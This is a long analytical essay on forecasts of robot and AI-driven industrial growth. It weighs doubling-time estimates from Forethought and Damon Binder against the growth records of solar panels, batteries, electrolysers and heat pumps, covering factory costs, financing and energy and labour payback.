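After citing the two-year doublings of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, Forethought expects early robot doublings to take "a few years, rather than months or decades". But in the summary of the same work, it expects automated factories and robots to copy themselves about once a year. The humanoid example takes 9 years with a one-year doubling time and 28 years with a three-year doubling time.

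The solar record fits the slower figure better, since Chinese solar output doubled every 2.6 years on average. It is most relevant to the early part of the expansion, because Forethought points out that robot makers could start by taking over existing factories and machines, much as solar firms bought equipment and materials from established industries. Once robot production had used up the spare capacity, robots and their factories would have to reproduce the whole supply chain, which solar manufacturers never had to do.

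Forethought also expects growth to accelerate as robots become easier to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the 9.3 doublings in the humanoid example would take a little over five years.

Solar growth hasn't accelerated in this way. Modules halved in price roughly every 2.3 doublings of cumulative production, but the doubling time of world output rose from 1.2 years between 2007 and 2011 to 1.9 years between 2019 and 2023. But solar panels do almost none of the work of making more panels, so the comparison doesn't rule out acceleration in robots. It does suggest that falling prices alone are not enough to make growth accelerate.

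One objection is that an expansion this fast would run out of materials. Forethought replies that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used resources more efficiently, found substitutes or improved mining, though it says the question needs more research. Solar manufacturers did all three, but they still lost a year or two of growth to polysilicon shortages.

The choice of data is another weakness. Value added in manufacturing includes food, medicines and clothing, which can't be used to build factories. The capital figure also leaves out the mines, power plants and construction firms that factories depend on. A better estimate would have to trace purchases from one industry to the next.

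### How fast a whole economy could copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). These tables are the US government's record of what each industry buys from the others. Binder assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, has replaced all human labour in production.

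Supplying materials slows growth because it uses machines that could otherwise build more machines. Suppose one machine can build one new machine a year, and each new machine contains two tonnes of steel. If making the steel required no machines, the number of machines could grow at a rate of 100% a year. If making two tonnes of steel a year takes half a machine's capacity, the economy needs 1.5 machines to add one a year, and the growth rate falls to 67%. With continuous compounding, the doubling time rises from 0.7 years to just over one. Growing at that rate also requires two machines building machines for every one making steel.

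The mathematician John von Neumann devised a way to calculate this maximum rate for many industries at once. Binder applies this method to about 400 American industries, using their 2017 production methods, and finds a doubling time of roughly one year. The table is based on Binder's series of technical posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row adds another cost to those above it.

| Cost added | Doubling time at current plant hours (years) | Doubling time with plants staffed around the clock (years) |
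|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delivery and construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People's consumption of part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

If plants keep their current hours and some output goes to consumption, the doubling time is three years, slightly longer than the average for Chinese solar. But this figure is for a whole industrial economy, including its mines and steelworks, whereas solar manufacturers could buy from mines and steelworks that already existed.

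Construction time has a fairly small effect on the result. Binder assumes an average delay of six months before money and materials for buildings become productive, which corresponds to about a year of construction because the materials go in gradually. With a two-year delay for buildings and about a month for equipment, an economy running its plants around the clock would still double in about 1.4 years, before allowing for consumption or costlier mining.

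Robot costs matter more than Binder suggests in his essay. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time. At $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. In the technical posts, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time at current plant hours from 1.2 to 2.1 years, although Binder claims in the essay that even an increase that large would not affect growth much. Today's Chinese industrial humanoids cost roughly $44,000 to $73,000 and are about half as efficient as people, which puts them between the original case and the tenfold case.

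These rates also assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy, and construction would rise from about 5% to nearly 20%. Changing the mix takes time. Binder expects that if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double, then only two more to double again. With longer construction delays or more consumption, the first doubling would take closer to five years. Electricity generation takes this long to double because power plants need a lot of capital and the economy already has so many of them, whereas the machinery industry is small enough to double in months.

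Past industries play little part in the calculation. Binder mentions that Leontief, who invented input-output tables, used them in 1945 to predict how much steel America would need in 1950, and came within a few percent. That is good evidence that the method works in a familiar economy, but an economy without workers would be a much harder test. For construction speed, *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, which it reports was built in 168 days. Tesla needed eight months to start trial production there, so the 168 days probably cover only construction.

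Relying on solar power slows growth in this calculation. With plants running around the clock, an economy powered mainly by fossil fuels could double in 0.9 years, before accounting for delays and consumption. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030, it would take 1.5 years, because solar farms and batteries need much more capital to supply the same energy. With nuclear power, it would take 1.4 years. Four hours of storage would not last through the night, so a real solar economy would need more batteries or another source of power. Binder expects that, at today's costs, an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Burning fossil fuels would allow faster growth at first, but cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and emissions would limit the use of coal and gas.

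A high maximum rate doesn't show that anyone will reach it. Vasco Grilo, reposting Fin Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. As a practical reason for doubt, a contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* cites a robot company whose machines worked but still weren't everywhere six years later, probably because of thin margins and the work needed to make them reliable and maintain them. Waymo's self-driving taxis also work, but it will take years to build enough of them to replace most human-driven taxis.

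Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He argues that AGI should spread faster than cars or trains did because it would fit into workplaces more like a skilled employee than a new kind of machine. He adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

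The reply is reasonable if robots can do nearly everything. Industrial arms can't, and the cost of fitting each one into a production line has helped keep sales almost flat for years. Binder's estimate is therefore most useful as a limit on growth after full automation, and much less useful for a period when robots do some jobs well but still need people for the rest.

### The assumed speed-up from AI

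A forecast based on past industries also needs an assumption about how much AI would speed up engineering and construction. Denain and Rivière assume no speed-up, with ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers running the expansion. They mostly leave robots that build robots for later work. Their range for 2030 would therefore be too low if AI helped substantially before then.

Todd guesses that a superintelligence could expand production 2 to 10 times faster than past industries did, because AI would help manage factory construction and the first humanoids could work on the sites around the clock. He offers no measurements to support this range. His five-year estimate for converted car plants doesn't include the speed-up.

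Forethought derives its factor of two to four from differences between people and between firms. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Forethought supposes that AI could bring everyone close to the best, and rounds the gains to twofold for workers and threefold for firms. It reduces the combined factor of six to between two and four because new factories are hard to build quickly. It also expects AI to raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers before robots replace them, partly because many office workers would move to manual jobs.

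These studies measure existing differences in productivity, not the effect of AI. A productive firm may owe its lead to newer machines or a better product, which a less productive firm can't get just by following instructions. Forethought partly accounts for this by assuming that AI would bring firms up to a less extreme standard than it would workers. Higher output per worker also doesn't necessarily mean faster construction, because a well-run site can still wait months for a grid connection or a specialised machine.

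Binder assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers. The gains come from removing the limit on labour and running plants for longer hours. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews could plausibly build factories in three to six months, compared with one to two years for most factories today, but cites no project where AI or robots have done so. The main result doesn't depend on that estimate, because it allows about a year for construction.

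Ford took several times as long to open its Michigan battery plant as CALB and Leapmotor planned to take for theirs in China. This is indirect evidence that better organisation, experienced builders and faster permits can probably save a great deal of time. AI might help Western firms catch up with the best builders. But China already makes most of the world's humanoids and can build factories in months, so this would speed up world robot production much less than it would speed up a plant in Michigan.

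None of these estimates is based on a measured case of AI shortening factory construction, but they change the forecasts a lot. At a 2.5-year doubling time, humanoid robot output takes 23 years to reach 10 million a year. Forethought's factor would cut that to 6 to 12 years, and Todd's would cut it to 2 to 12 years.

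## What the fast industries shared, and whether robots share it

Forecasters who apply a solar or battery doubling time to robots assume, often without saying so, that robots will share the conditions that produced it. The table compares seven of those conditions. The last column covers both industrial arms and humanoids, which sometimes differ.

| Condition | Solar panels | Battery cells | Robots |
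|---|---|---|---|
| Standard product | Yes | Mostly, though carmakers test each cell | Arms need custom installation, and humanoid designs keep changing |
| Small, repeatable production lines | Yes, except for polysilicon | Yes, but slow to reach good yield | Probably for assembly, unproven for reducers at scale |
| Equipment for sale | Yes, including whole lines | Yes | General machine tools, but few complete lines |
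| Cheap credit | Yes | Yes | Growing in China |
| Assured demand | Guaranteed power prices | Car subsidies and sales targets | Weak so far |
| Rival firms and provinces | Yes | Yes, though fewer firms now | Yes |
| Inputs from a much larger economy | Yes, except for polysilicon and silver | Mostly, except for lithium | Mostly, except for reducers and a few other parts |

Robot makers already have plenty of rivals, and bigger industries supply most of their parts. They fall furthest short of the solar and battery industries in demand and in having a settled product.

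### A standard product from small production lines

The developer of a solar farm can swap one maker's panels for another's with little redesign. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt argue that simple, standardized technologies like this become cheaper faster. They sorted energy technologies by complexity (how many parts a design has and how strongly those parts affect each other) and by how much suppliers must adapt the product to each customer or site, then compared learning rates. Costs have fallen fastest for solar modules and LED lamps, which are simple and standardized. Wind turbines are in the middle. Nuclear plants are complex and need adapting to each site, and in some countries they became more expensive as builders gained experience.

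A firm that makes a simple, standard product repeats the same work millions of times and can improve one step without redesigning the rest. Deciding which technologies count as simple takes judgement, and someone who already knows which costs fell may be inclined to call those technologies simple. But this explanation for falling costs fits industrial arms well, since custom installation often still costs more than the arm.

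Humanoid makers hope to avoid that cost. If one body could do many jobs with only a change of software, customers would not need to build a workstation around it, and the machine, though complex, would be standard. For now, designs differ even in basics such as the number of joints in a hand, so a parts supplier can't count on selling the same component for years.

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (2020), by Charlie Wilson and colleagues, uses historical data to compare energy technologies, from household appliances to power stations, by the size or cost of a single unit. Technologies with smaller units spread faster, measured by the time they took to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual market. They also had higher learning rates and carried less risk for investors, since a firm that builds many small units can correct an early mistake cheaply.

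These are correlations, and small products differ from power stations in many other ways. The speed comparison also leaves out technologies that never filled their markets, because they have no completion time to measure.

A humanoid's unit cost is much closer to a car's than to a solar panel's. A 600-watt panel costs about $54 at the 2025 price, and even a relatively cheap Chinese industrial humanoid costs about 800 times as much. Wilson and colleagues' results therefore suggest that robots will spread more slowly than panels but faster than power stations.

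A small product may also need a large factory, as polysilicon does. Robot assembly is probably more like solar module assembly, because a firm can add one line at a time. Reducer makers can also add machine tools gradually, because they don't need the shared distillation columns of a chemical plant. Keeping millions of gears within tolerance may be harder than adding the machines.

### Machines for sale

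Solar manufacturers' choice of cell design shows how much it matters whether firms can buy production machines. In 2019 Chinese manufacturers were considering the heterojunction cell as one possible successor to the standard PERC cell, but China had no low-cost suppliers of the machines to make it. According to PV Tech's *Solar PV capex trending at US$9 billion annually* (2019), the coating machines alone could cost more than an entire standard line. TOPCon, a rival design, could use much of the existing equipment.

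By 2023 TOPCon had 26.5% of the market and heterojunction had 2.6%, according to CPIA figures in TaiyangNews' *Chinese Solar Industry To Get Bigger & Better In 2024* (2024). The same firms, with the same lenders and customers, could make either design. The supply of machines therefore probably explains much of the gap, although heterojunction cells also needed a more expensive silver paste.

PV Tech found that some Chinese toolmakers depended so heavily on one or two panel makers that they had almost become in-house departments.

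In the 2000s, solar firms could buy whole production lines. Robot makers can buy machine tools, motor-winding machines and circuit-board equipment from established suppliers, but a newcomer can't yet order a complete, proven line for making humanoids. Toolmakers have little reason to develop one while humanoid designs keep changing and each maker needs to build only a few thousand robots a year.

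### Why fast growth needed credit

Solar firms grew much faster than their profits alone would have allowed. *The capital intensity of photovoltaics manufacturing* (Powell, Fu and colleagues, 2015) calculated how fast a manufacturer could expand without taking on more debt relative to its own capital. In its model, a new American factory handling every step from wafer to module would cost 68 cents per watt of yearly capacity at 2014 prices, or $1.01 if the firm also made polysilicon.

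For one watt of wafer-to-module capacity, the firm must invest about 85 cents, including the cash needed to run the factory, and it borrows half. It sells each watt for 85 cents, and 15% of that, or about 13 cents, is operating profit. After about 2 cents of interest and 3 cents of tax, 8 cents remain. If the owners reinvest all 8 cents, their 42-cent share grows by 19%. Lenders can then lend 19% more without taking on more risk, so the factory can grow by 19% a year.

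| Case | Yearly growth in capacity | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No new borrowing | 9% | 8.0 |
| Debt kept equal to owners' capital | 19% | 4.0 |
| The same, with a 25% profit margin | 39% | 2.1 |
| What the world industry did, 2003–2013 | 51% | 1.7 |

To grow at 51% with a 15% margin, the firm would have needed about five dollars of debt for every dollar of its own capital, or a factory that cost about 75% less relative to yearly sales. Many real firms also raised money by selling new shares, so the table overstates the limit. The limit still helps explain why so many large manufacturers were deep in debt when prices fell. More than 15 companies ranked among the world's five largest module makers at some point within a decade, and six of them had gone bankrupt or been bought by 2015.

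Public money eased the financing limit on factory growth in China. PV Tech's *Second major capex cycle underway as PV industry enters new phase* notes that regional bodies in Asia often helped pay for factory buildings. That help left firms with less to finance before they could expand.

Cheaper factories relaxed the limit only a little. PV Tech reports that by 2019 a Chinese factory from ingot to module cost about 15 cents per watt of yearly capacity. Modules then sold for only 20 to 25 cents per watt, so the factory cost 0.6 to 0.75 times its yearly sales, not much better than the 0.8 in Powell and colleagues' model. Most of the saving had gone to buyers through lower panel prices, and firms still needed outside money to grow quickly.

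### What a factory costs

The table shows how factory cost per unit of capacity has changed. The entries cover different stages and countries, so comparisons are safest between similar rows.

| Factory | Year | Cost per unit of yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, ingot to module | 2010–2011 | 45–75 cents a watt |
| Solar, ingot to module, China | 2019 | about 15 cents a watt |
| Polysilicon, US model plant | 2014 | 33 cents a watt |
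| Polysilicon, China, equipment only | 2021 | about 5 cents a watt |
| Battery cells, China | 2018 | about $62 million per GWh |
| Battery cells, China | 2026 | about $29 million per GWh |
| Battery cells and packs, United States | 2014 | $115–145 million per GWh |
| Battery cells and packs, United States | 2026 | $75–150 million per GWh |

The range in the first row comes from PV Tech's estimate that factories cost three to five times as much in 2010 and 2011 as in 2019. The 2021 polysilicon figure comes from *China PV Industry Development Roadmap* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which put equipment for 1,000 tonnes a year at 103 million yuan. A panel then used about 3 grams of silicon per watt. The 2018 battery figure comes from a plant that CATL planned when it listed its shares, with a budget of 9.86 billion yuan for 24 GWh a year. The 2014 figure comes from Tesla's plan for its Nevada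 factory, and the 2026 figures come from the Chinese building plans and the Ford plant already described.

Solar factories became cheaper as Chinese toolmakers undercut foreign ones and each line made more watts. By 2019, building a new 5 GW factory cost less than refitting five older 1 GW ones, according to PV Tech. This encouraged firms to build new capacity instead of updating what they had.

In 2015 Powell and colleagues estimated that a factory making a terawatt (1,000 GW) of solar panels a year would cost about $1 trillion. They meant the factory as an absurd example, but the world's module capacity passed a terawatt a year eight years later. At 2019 Chinese costs, building that much capacity, from ingot to module, would have cost $150 billion.

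### Cheaper factories or more investment

A doubling of capacity can come from more investment or from cheaper factories. One way to separate the two is to calculate the replacement value of the industry's factories, which is the cost of rebuilding them all at current prices.

For example, if capacity doubles every 2.5 years, it grows by 32% a year. If the cost of a new gigawatt of capacity also falls by 15% a year, the replacement value of the total capacity grows by a factor of 1.32 × 0.85 = 1.12, or 12% a year, and doubles only about every six years.

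| Industry | Doubling time of capacity (years) | Doubling time of replacement value (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| World solar, ingot to module, 2010–2019 | 3.4 | 8–27 |
| Chinese polysilicon, 2021–2023 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Chinese battery cells, 2020–2025 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.0–2.4 |

World module capacity rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2019, but the replacement value of the factories at most roughly doubled. PV Tech gives only a range for the earlier factory cost. Even at the low end of that range, most of the growth in gigawatts came from cheaper and more productive factories. Yearly spending on ingot-to-module plants stayed near $9 billion from 2017 to 2019, while capacity kept growing.

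The boom that followed took far more money. China's polysilicon output rose from 505,000 tonnes in 2021 to 1.43 million tonnes in 2023, while the cost of a new plant fell only from 103 million to 90 million yuan per 1,000 tonnes. The table uses output as a stand-in for capacity, so its doubling times for polysilicon are approximate. But most of the increase must have come from new capacity, because output per tonne of capacity could not have risen enough to explain it.

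Spending estimates also show a surge. PV Tech's *Chinese companies grab 91% of record US$27 billion PV capex in 2022* puts solar capital spending in 2022 at three times the 2019 level, though the 2022 figure seems to include polysilicon. Clean Investment Monitor counts $100 billion of investment in solar manufacturing in 2023 but only $31 billion in 2025.

The cost of battery factories fell more slowly, by about 9% a year between CATL's 2018 plan and the plans of 2026. Cell makers therefore had to invest more each year to grow as they did. The 9% figure comes from comparing one company's budget with a group of announcements, and it could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

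Forecasts of robot production often mix doubling the value of capital with doubling production capacity. Forethought's first method estimates how fast an economy can reproduce its capital, while the solar record of the 2010s mostly shows how fast capacity can grow when each unit of capital produces more. If robot factories did not become cheaper per unit of capacity, their replacement value would have to double every 2.5 years for capacity to double that fast. The replacement value of solar factories grew more slowly than that in the 2010s.

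### A rough estimate for robots

No published estimate of factory cost per robot of yearly capacity seems to exist. Denain and Rivière estimate floor space, staff and building times, but not cost. They expect a humanoid factory to make about as many robots per square foot as a car plant makes cars, so the cost of a car plant can serve as a rough substitute. A new car plant often costs $1–2 billion and makes 200,000 to 300,000 cars a year, or $3,000 to $10,000 per car of yearly capacity.

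At that cost, final assembly plants for 10 million humanoids a year would require $30–100 billion. Investors put about $100 billion into solar factories in 2023 alone. Parts factories would add to the total, perhaps greatly, but the cost of assembly plants probably would not stop an expansion of this size.

By the same estimate, a humanoid that sells for $44,000 brings in several times what its share of the assembly plant cost. Powell and colleagues' method suggests that a maker earning a 15% margin could therefore fund growth of around 50% a year or more from its own profits. If the price fell to $10,000, the limit on self-funded growth would drop to between 15% and 40% a year. Cheaper robots would attract more buyers but leave makers more dependent on lenders, as cheaper panels did for solar firms. Many humanoid makers probably do not earn 15% now and already depend on investors.

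### How far "coordinated" fits

People often describe China's expansion in solar and batteries as coordinated, which is partly right. The IEA attributes China's position to a long-term industrial strategy and to consistent signals about domestic demand in successive five-year plans. In *Beyond the "Marshall Plan"*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2025) argues that deliberate policy set only the general direction, and that the capacity itself came from private ambition and waves of national and local subsidy. He attributes to Wood Mackenzie a widely quoted estimate that Chinese subsidies to solar manufacturers totaled $50 billion between 2011 and 2023.

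Local officials in China were under pressure to meet growth targets and traded "capacity for GDP", according to the ratings agency China Lianhe Credit Rating (2025). To attract factories, they offered firms ready-built plants, cheap land and tax cuts. Solar appealed to them because its factories opened quickly and seemed to carry little risk.

"Coordinated" therefore describes demand much better than supply. Governments set targets, guaranteed prices and required carmakers to sell electric vehicles. But wafer makers added capacity in 2021 when half of their capacity was idle and polysilicon was scarce, which a planner matching one stage of production to the next would not have allowed. Nor would a planner have chosen the later fall in Chinese investment in clean-technology manufacturing, from $189 billion in 2023 to $60 billion in 2025 by Clean Investment Monitor's count.

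A defender of the term could reply that Beijing accepted the waste to dominate the industry. Tooze goes further, arguing that the capacity is about the right size because stabilising the climate would take 700 to 1,000 GW of new panels a year. These arguments address whether the result was useful but don't show that firms agreed on how much to build. The central government has spent the past two years trying to stop them from building more.

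Competition probably made the growth faster, as when solar firms rushed to replace their PERC lines. China's 150 or more humanoid companies face similar pressure, and provinces already compete for them. But judging by solar, these companies will build too much capacity in the stages of production that are easiest to enter, probably final assembly, and too little in the hardest. A forecaster who assumes coordinated expansion would miss that mismatch.

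Assured demand is harder to copy. Feed-in tariffs worked because a meter could measure exactly how much electricity a panel produced, but there is no equally simple measure of a robot's useful work. A government could pay buyers for each robot instead, but firms readily claimed China's early electric-car subsidies for cars that were unfinished or unused. Orders from state companies avoid some of these problems because the buyer has to use the machines, though so far those orders are small compared with the market German households once provided for solar.

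### Choosing examples that are known to have grown

Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars became popular examples of fast growth after they had grown fast. Looking only at these is a bit like estimating a new restaurant's prospects from the history of McDonald's. A fairer test would look at technologies that people expected to grow, whether or not they did.

In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), Gregory Nemet asks whether other technologies could follow solar's path, which he traces using interviews, price data and policy records. American laboratories developed the early cells, and Japan created some of the first commercial uses. Germany later paid for a mass market, Australian universities trained engineers who went on to build Chinese firms, and China scaled up production. No country planned the whole process. Nemet draws lessons for small nuclear reactors and for machines that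 remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Nemet also warns that solar took too long to develop to serve as a model without changes. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon cell in 1954. The usual benchmark begins 56 years later, in 2010, when solar cells already worked and had paying customers. Industrial arms have a similarly long history, but general-purpose humanoids do not. Humanoid makers are trying to scale up production while still working out how to make their robots useful.

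Electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, provide a test of the benchmark outside solar. In *Probabilistic Feasibility Space of Scaling Up Green Hydrogen Supply* (2022), Adrian Odenweller and colleagues modelled what would happen if electrolysers grew as fast as wind and solar power had. They ran many simulations with different starting capacities, growth rates and levels of demand, using an S-shaped curve that starts exponentially and slows as it approaches demand. Even at wind and solar's pace, hydrogen made this way would probably supply less than 1% of the world's final energy until 2035. Faster growth was possible in simulations modelled on wartime and other emergency expansions.

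Green hydrogen's small starting base turned out to be a serious problem. Odenweller and Falko Ueckerdt later tracked 190 projects and found that developers had finished only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023 on time (*The Green Hydrogen Ambition and Implementation Gap*, 2025). Installed capacity still rose from about 0.5 GW at the end of 2021 to 2 GW at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's hydrogen reviews. It doubled every 1.5 years, as fast as solar wafers in their best period, but the total remained tiny.

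Electrolyser factories grew even faster. The IEA put their capacity at 8 GW a year in 2021 and 11 GW in 2022, and its later hydrogen review gives 25 GW for the end of 2023. Buyers installed less than 1 GW that year. Electrolysers had government support, Chinese manufacturers and units that factories could make repeatedly, but they lacked customers willing to pay the high price of the hydrogen. The IEA's figures from 2023 gave an early warning. If developers built everything they had announced, output in 2030 would reach over 60% of what the agency's net-zero path required, but the projects they had committed to would provide less than 10%.

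Heat pumps are another disappointing case. They are small, familiar products made in large factories, and in 2022 European governments were eager to replace Russian gas. The IEA found that almost all the factory expansions announced worldwide were in Europe. European sales then fell in 2023 and 2024, as gas prices dropped and governments changed their subsidies. Each heat pump also needs an installer, and the house often needs changes, much as a robot arm needs an integrator.

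These cases don't give us a corrected doubling time, because they are only a few examples and I could have chosen others.

The full range of existing robots is a less selective sample. Denain and Rivière put the average doubling time across their five types of robot at about three years.

### One industry inside a large economy

A single industry can also grow by taking workers, materials and power from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy can't do. Solar took a lot for its size, but hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. The Chinese solar industry employed 589,000 people directly in 2022, according to TaiyangNews, or about 0.08% of the country's workers. At constant productivity, its output would have to double about ten times before it employed most of the country's workers.

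Solar manufacturing also needed fewer workers per unit of output as it grew. Polysilicon plants made 39.9 tonnes per worker in 2021, 11% more than in 2020, according to Wang and colleagues, who expected newer plants to raise that to 53.8 tonnes.

The solar industry also needed little capital relative to the world economy. VDMA's *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026) estimates world cell capacity at 1,260 GW a year. At 2019 Chinese costs, rebuilding that capacity from ingot to module would take about $190 billion, less than 0.2% of one year's world economic output.

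Electricity is the most interesting case because solar factories use it to make panels that generate it. In *Energy Balance of the Global Photovoltaic (PV) Industry* (2013), Michael Dale and Sally Benson asked whether the industry as a whole had produced more electricity than it used. They combined published estimates of the energy needed to make and install solar systems with data on where those systems were and how much electricity they generated.

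Whether a growing solar industry supplies net electricity depends on its growth rate as well as on its panels. Suppose a panel takes 2.5 years to generate as much electricity as it took to make, and the number of panels grows by 40% a year. Making the new panels then uses 2.5 × 40% = 100% of the electricity the existing panels generate, leaving none for other uses. If growth is faster, the industry has to draw power from other sources, even though every panel eventually generates as much electricity as it took to make.

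Dale and Benson found that the solar industry was still a net consumer of electricity in 2010. They thought it had probably become a net producer by 2012, and that before 2020 it would make up for the electricity its early growth had used. The industry therefore relied on power from coal, gas and other plants during some of its fastest growth. An economy powered only by its own solar panels could not have added panels that fast.

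The balance has since improved. A panel now repays its energy in about a year, so making enough panels for even the 31% growth in 2025 would have used less than a third of the installed panels' output. Wang and colleagues' figures for China allow a partial check. Making 505,000 tonnes of polysilicon in 2021, at 63 kWh a kilogram, took about 32 TWh. Chinese solar panels generated 326 TWh that year, about ten times as much. The 32 TWh leaves out the later manufacturing stages, but it includes polysilicon for the many panels China exported. Solar's early dependence on other power sources is therefore a weaker objection now than in 2010.

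### Robots that supply their own labour

People who expect an industrial explosion reply that the most important difference between robots and panels is that a capable robot supplies labour and could help build the next factory, while a panel supplies only electricity. Expansion would then no longer require taking workers from other parts of the economy.

Dale and Benson's calculation also applies to labour. If half of a humanoid's 300,000-yuan price pays for human work in the supply chain, which is Forethought's rough share for capital goods, then each robot takes 150,000 yuan of labour to make. At today's efficiency, on a single shift, it saves 40,000 yuan of labour a year, so it takes 3.75 years to save as much labour as went into making it. If the number of robots grows by more than about 27% a year, making new ones takes more labour than the existing ones save. Humanoid numbers are growing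 far faster than that, so the industry probably uses more labour than it saves, just as the solar industry once used more electricity than its panels generated.

Better robots would change the result. A 100,000-yuan humanoid that worked as well as a person for two shifts a day would save 160,000 yuan a year and, in under four months, do as much work as went into building it. Doubling the number of such robots every 2.5 years would use about a tenth of their work. On labour, the reply is convincing if robots become both cheap and capable, but it does not apply to the robots on sale now.

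Robots would help less with assembly than with construction, mining and parts factories, because assembly needs few workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take at most 120,000 factory staff. Even if robots were half as efficient as people, less than 3% of one year's output could do that work. Denain and Rivière expect robots to shorten the timelines only after the first few waves of production, since there would be too few capable robots before then.

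More labour also does not remove the need for machines, materials and power, which is why even an economy with free labour takes about a year to double in Binder's model. Extra workers can build a power plant faster, but someone still has to make the turbines.

This matters more the larger the expansion is. At $10,000 each, 10 million humanoids a year would be worth $100 billion, less than 0.1% of world economic output, so the solar and battery record would be a reasonable comparison. A billion a year would be worth $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of world output, and steelworks, mines and power plants would have to grow along with the robot factories.
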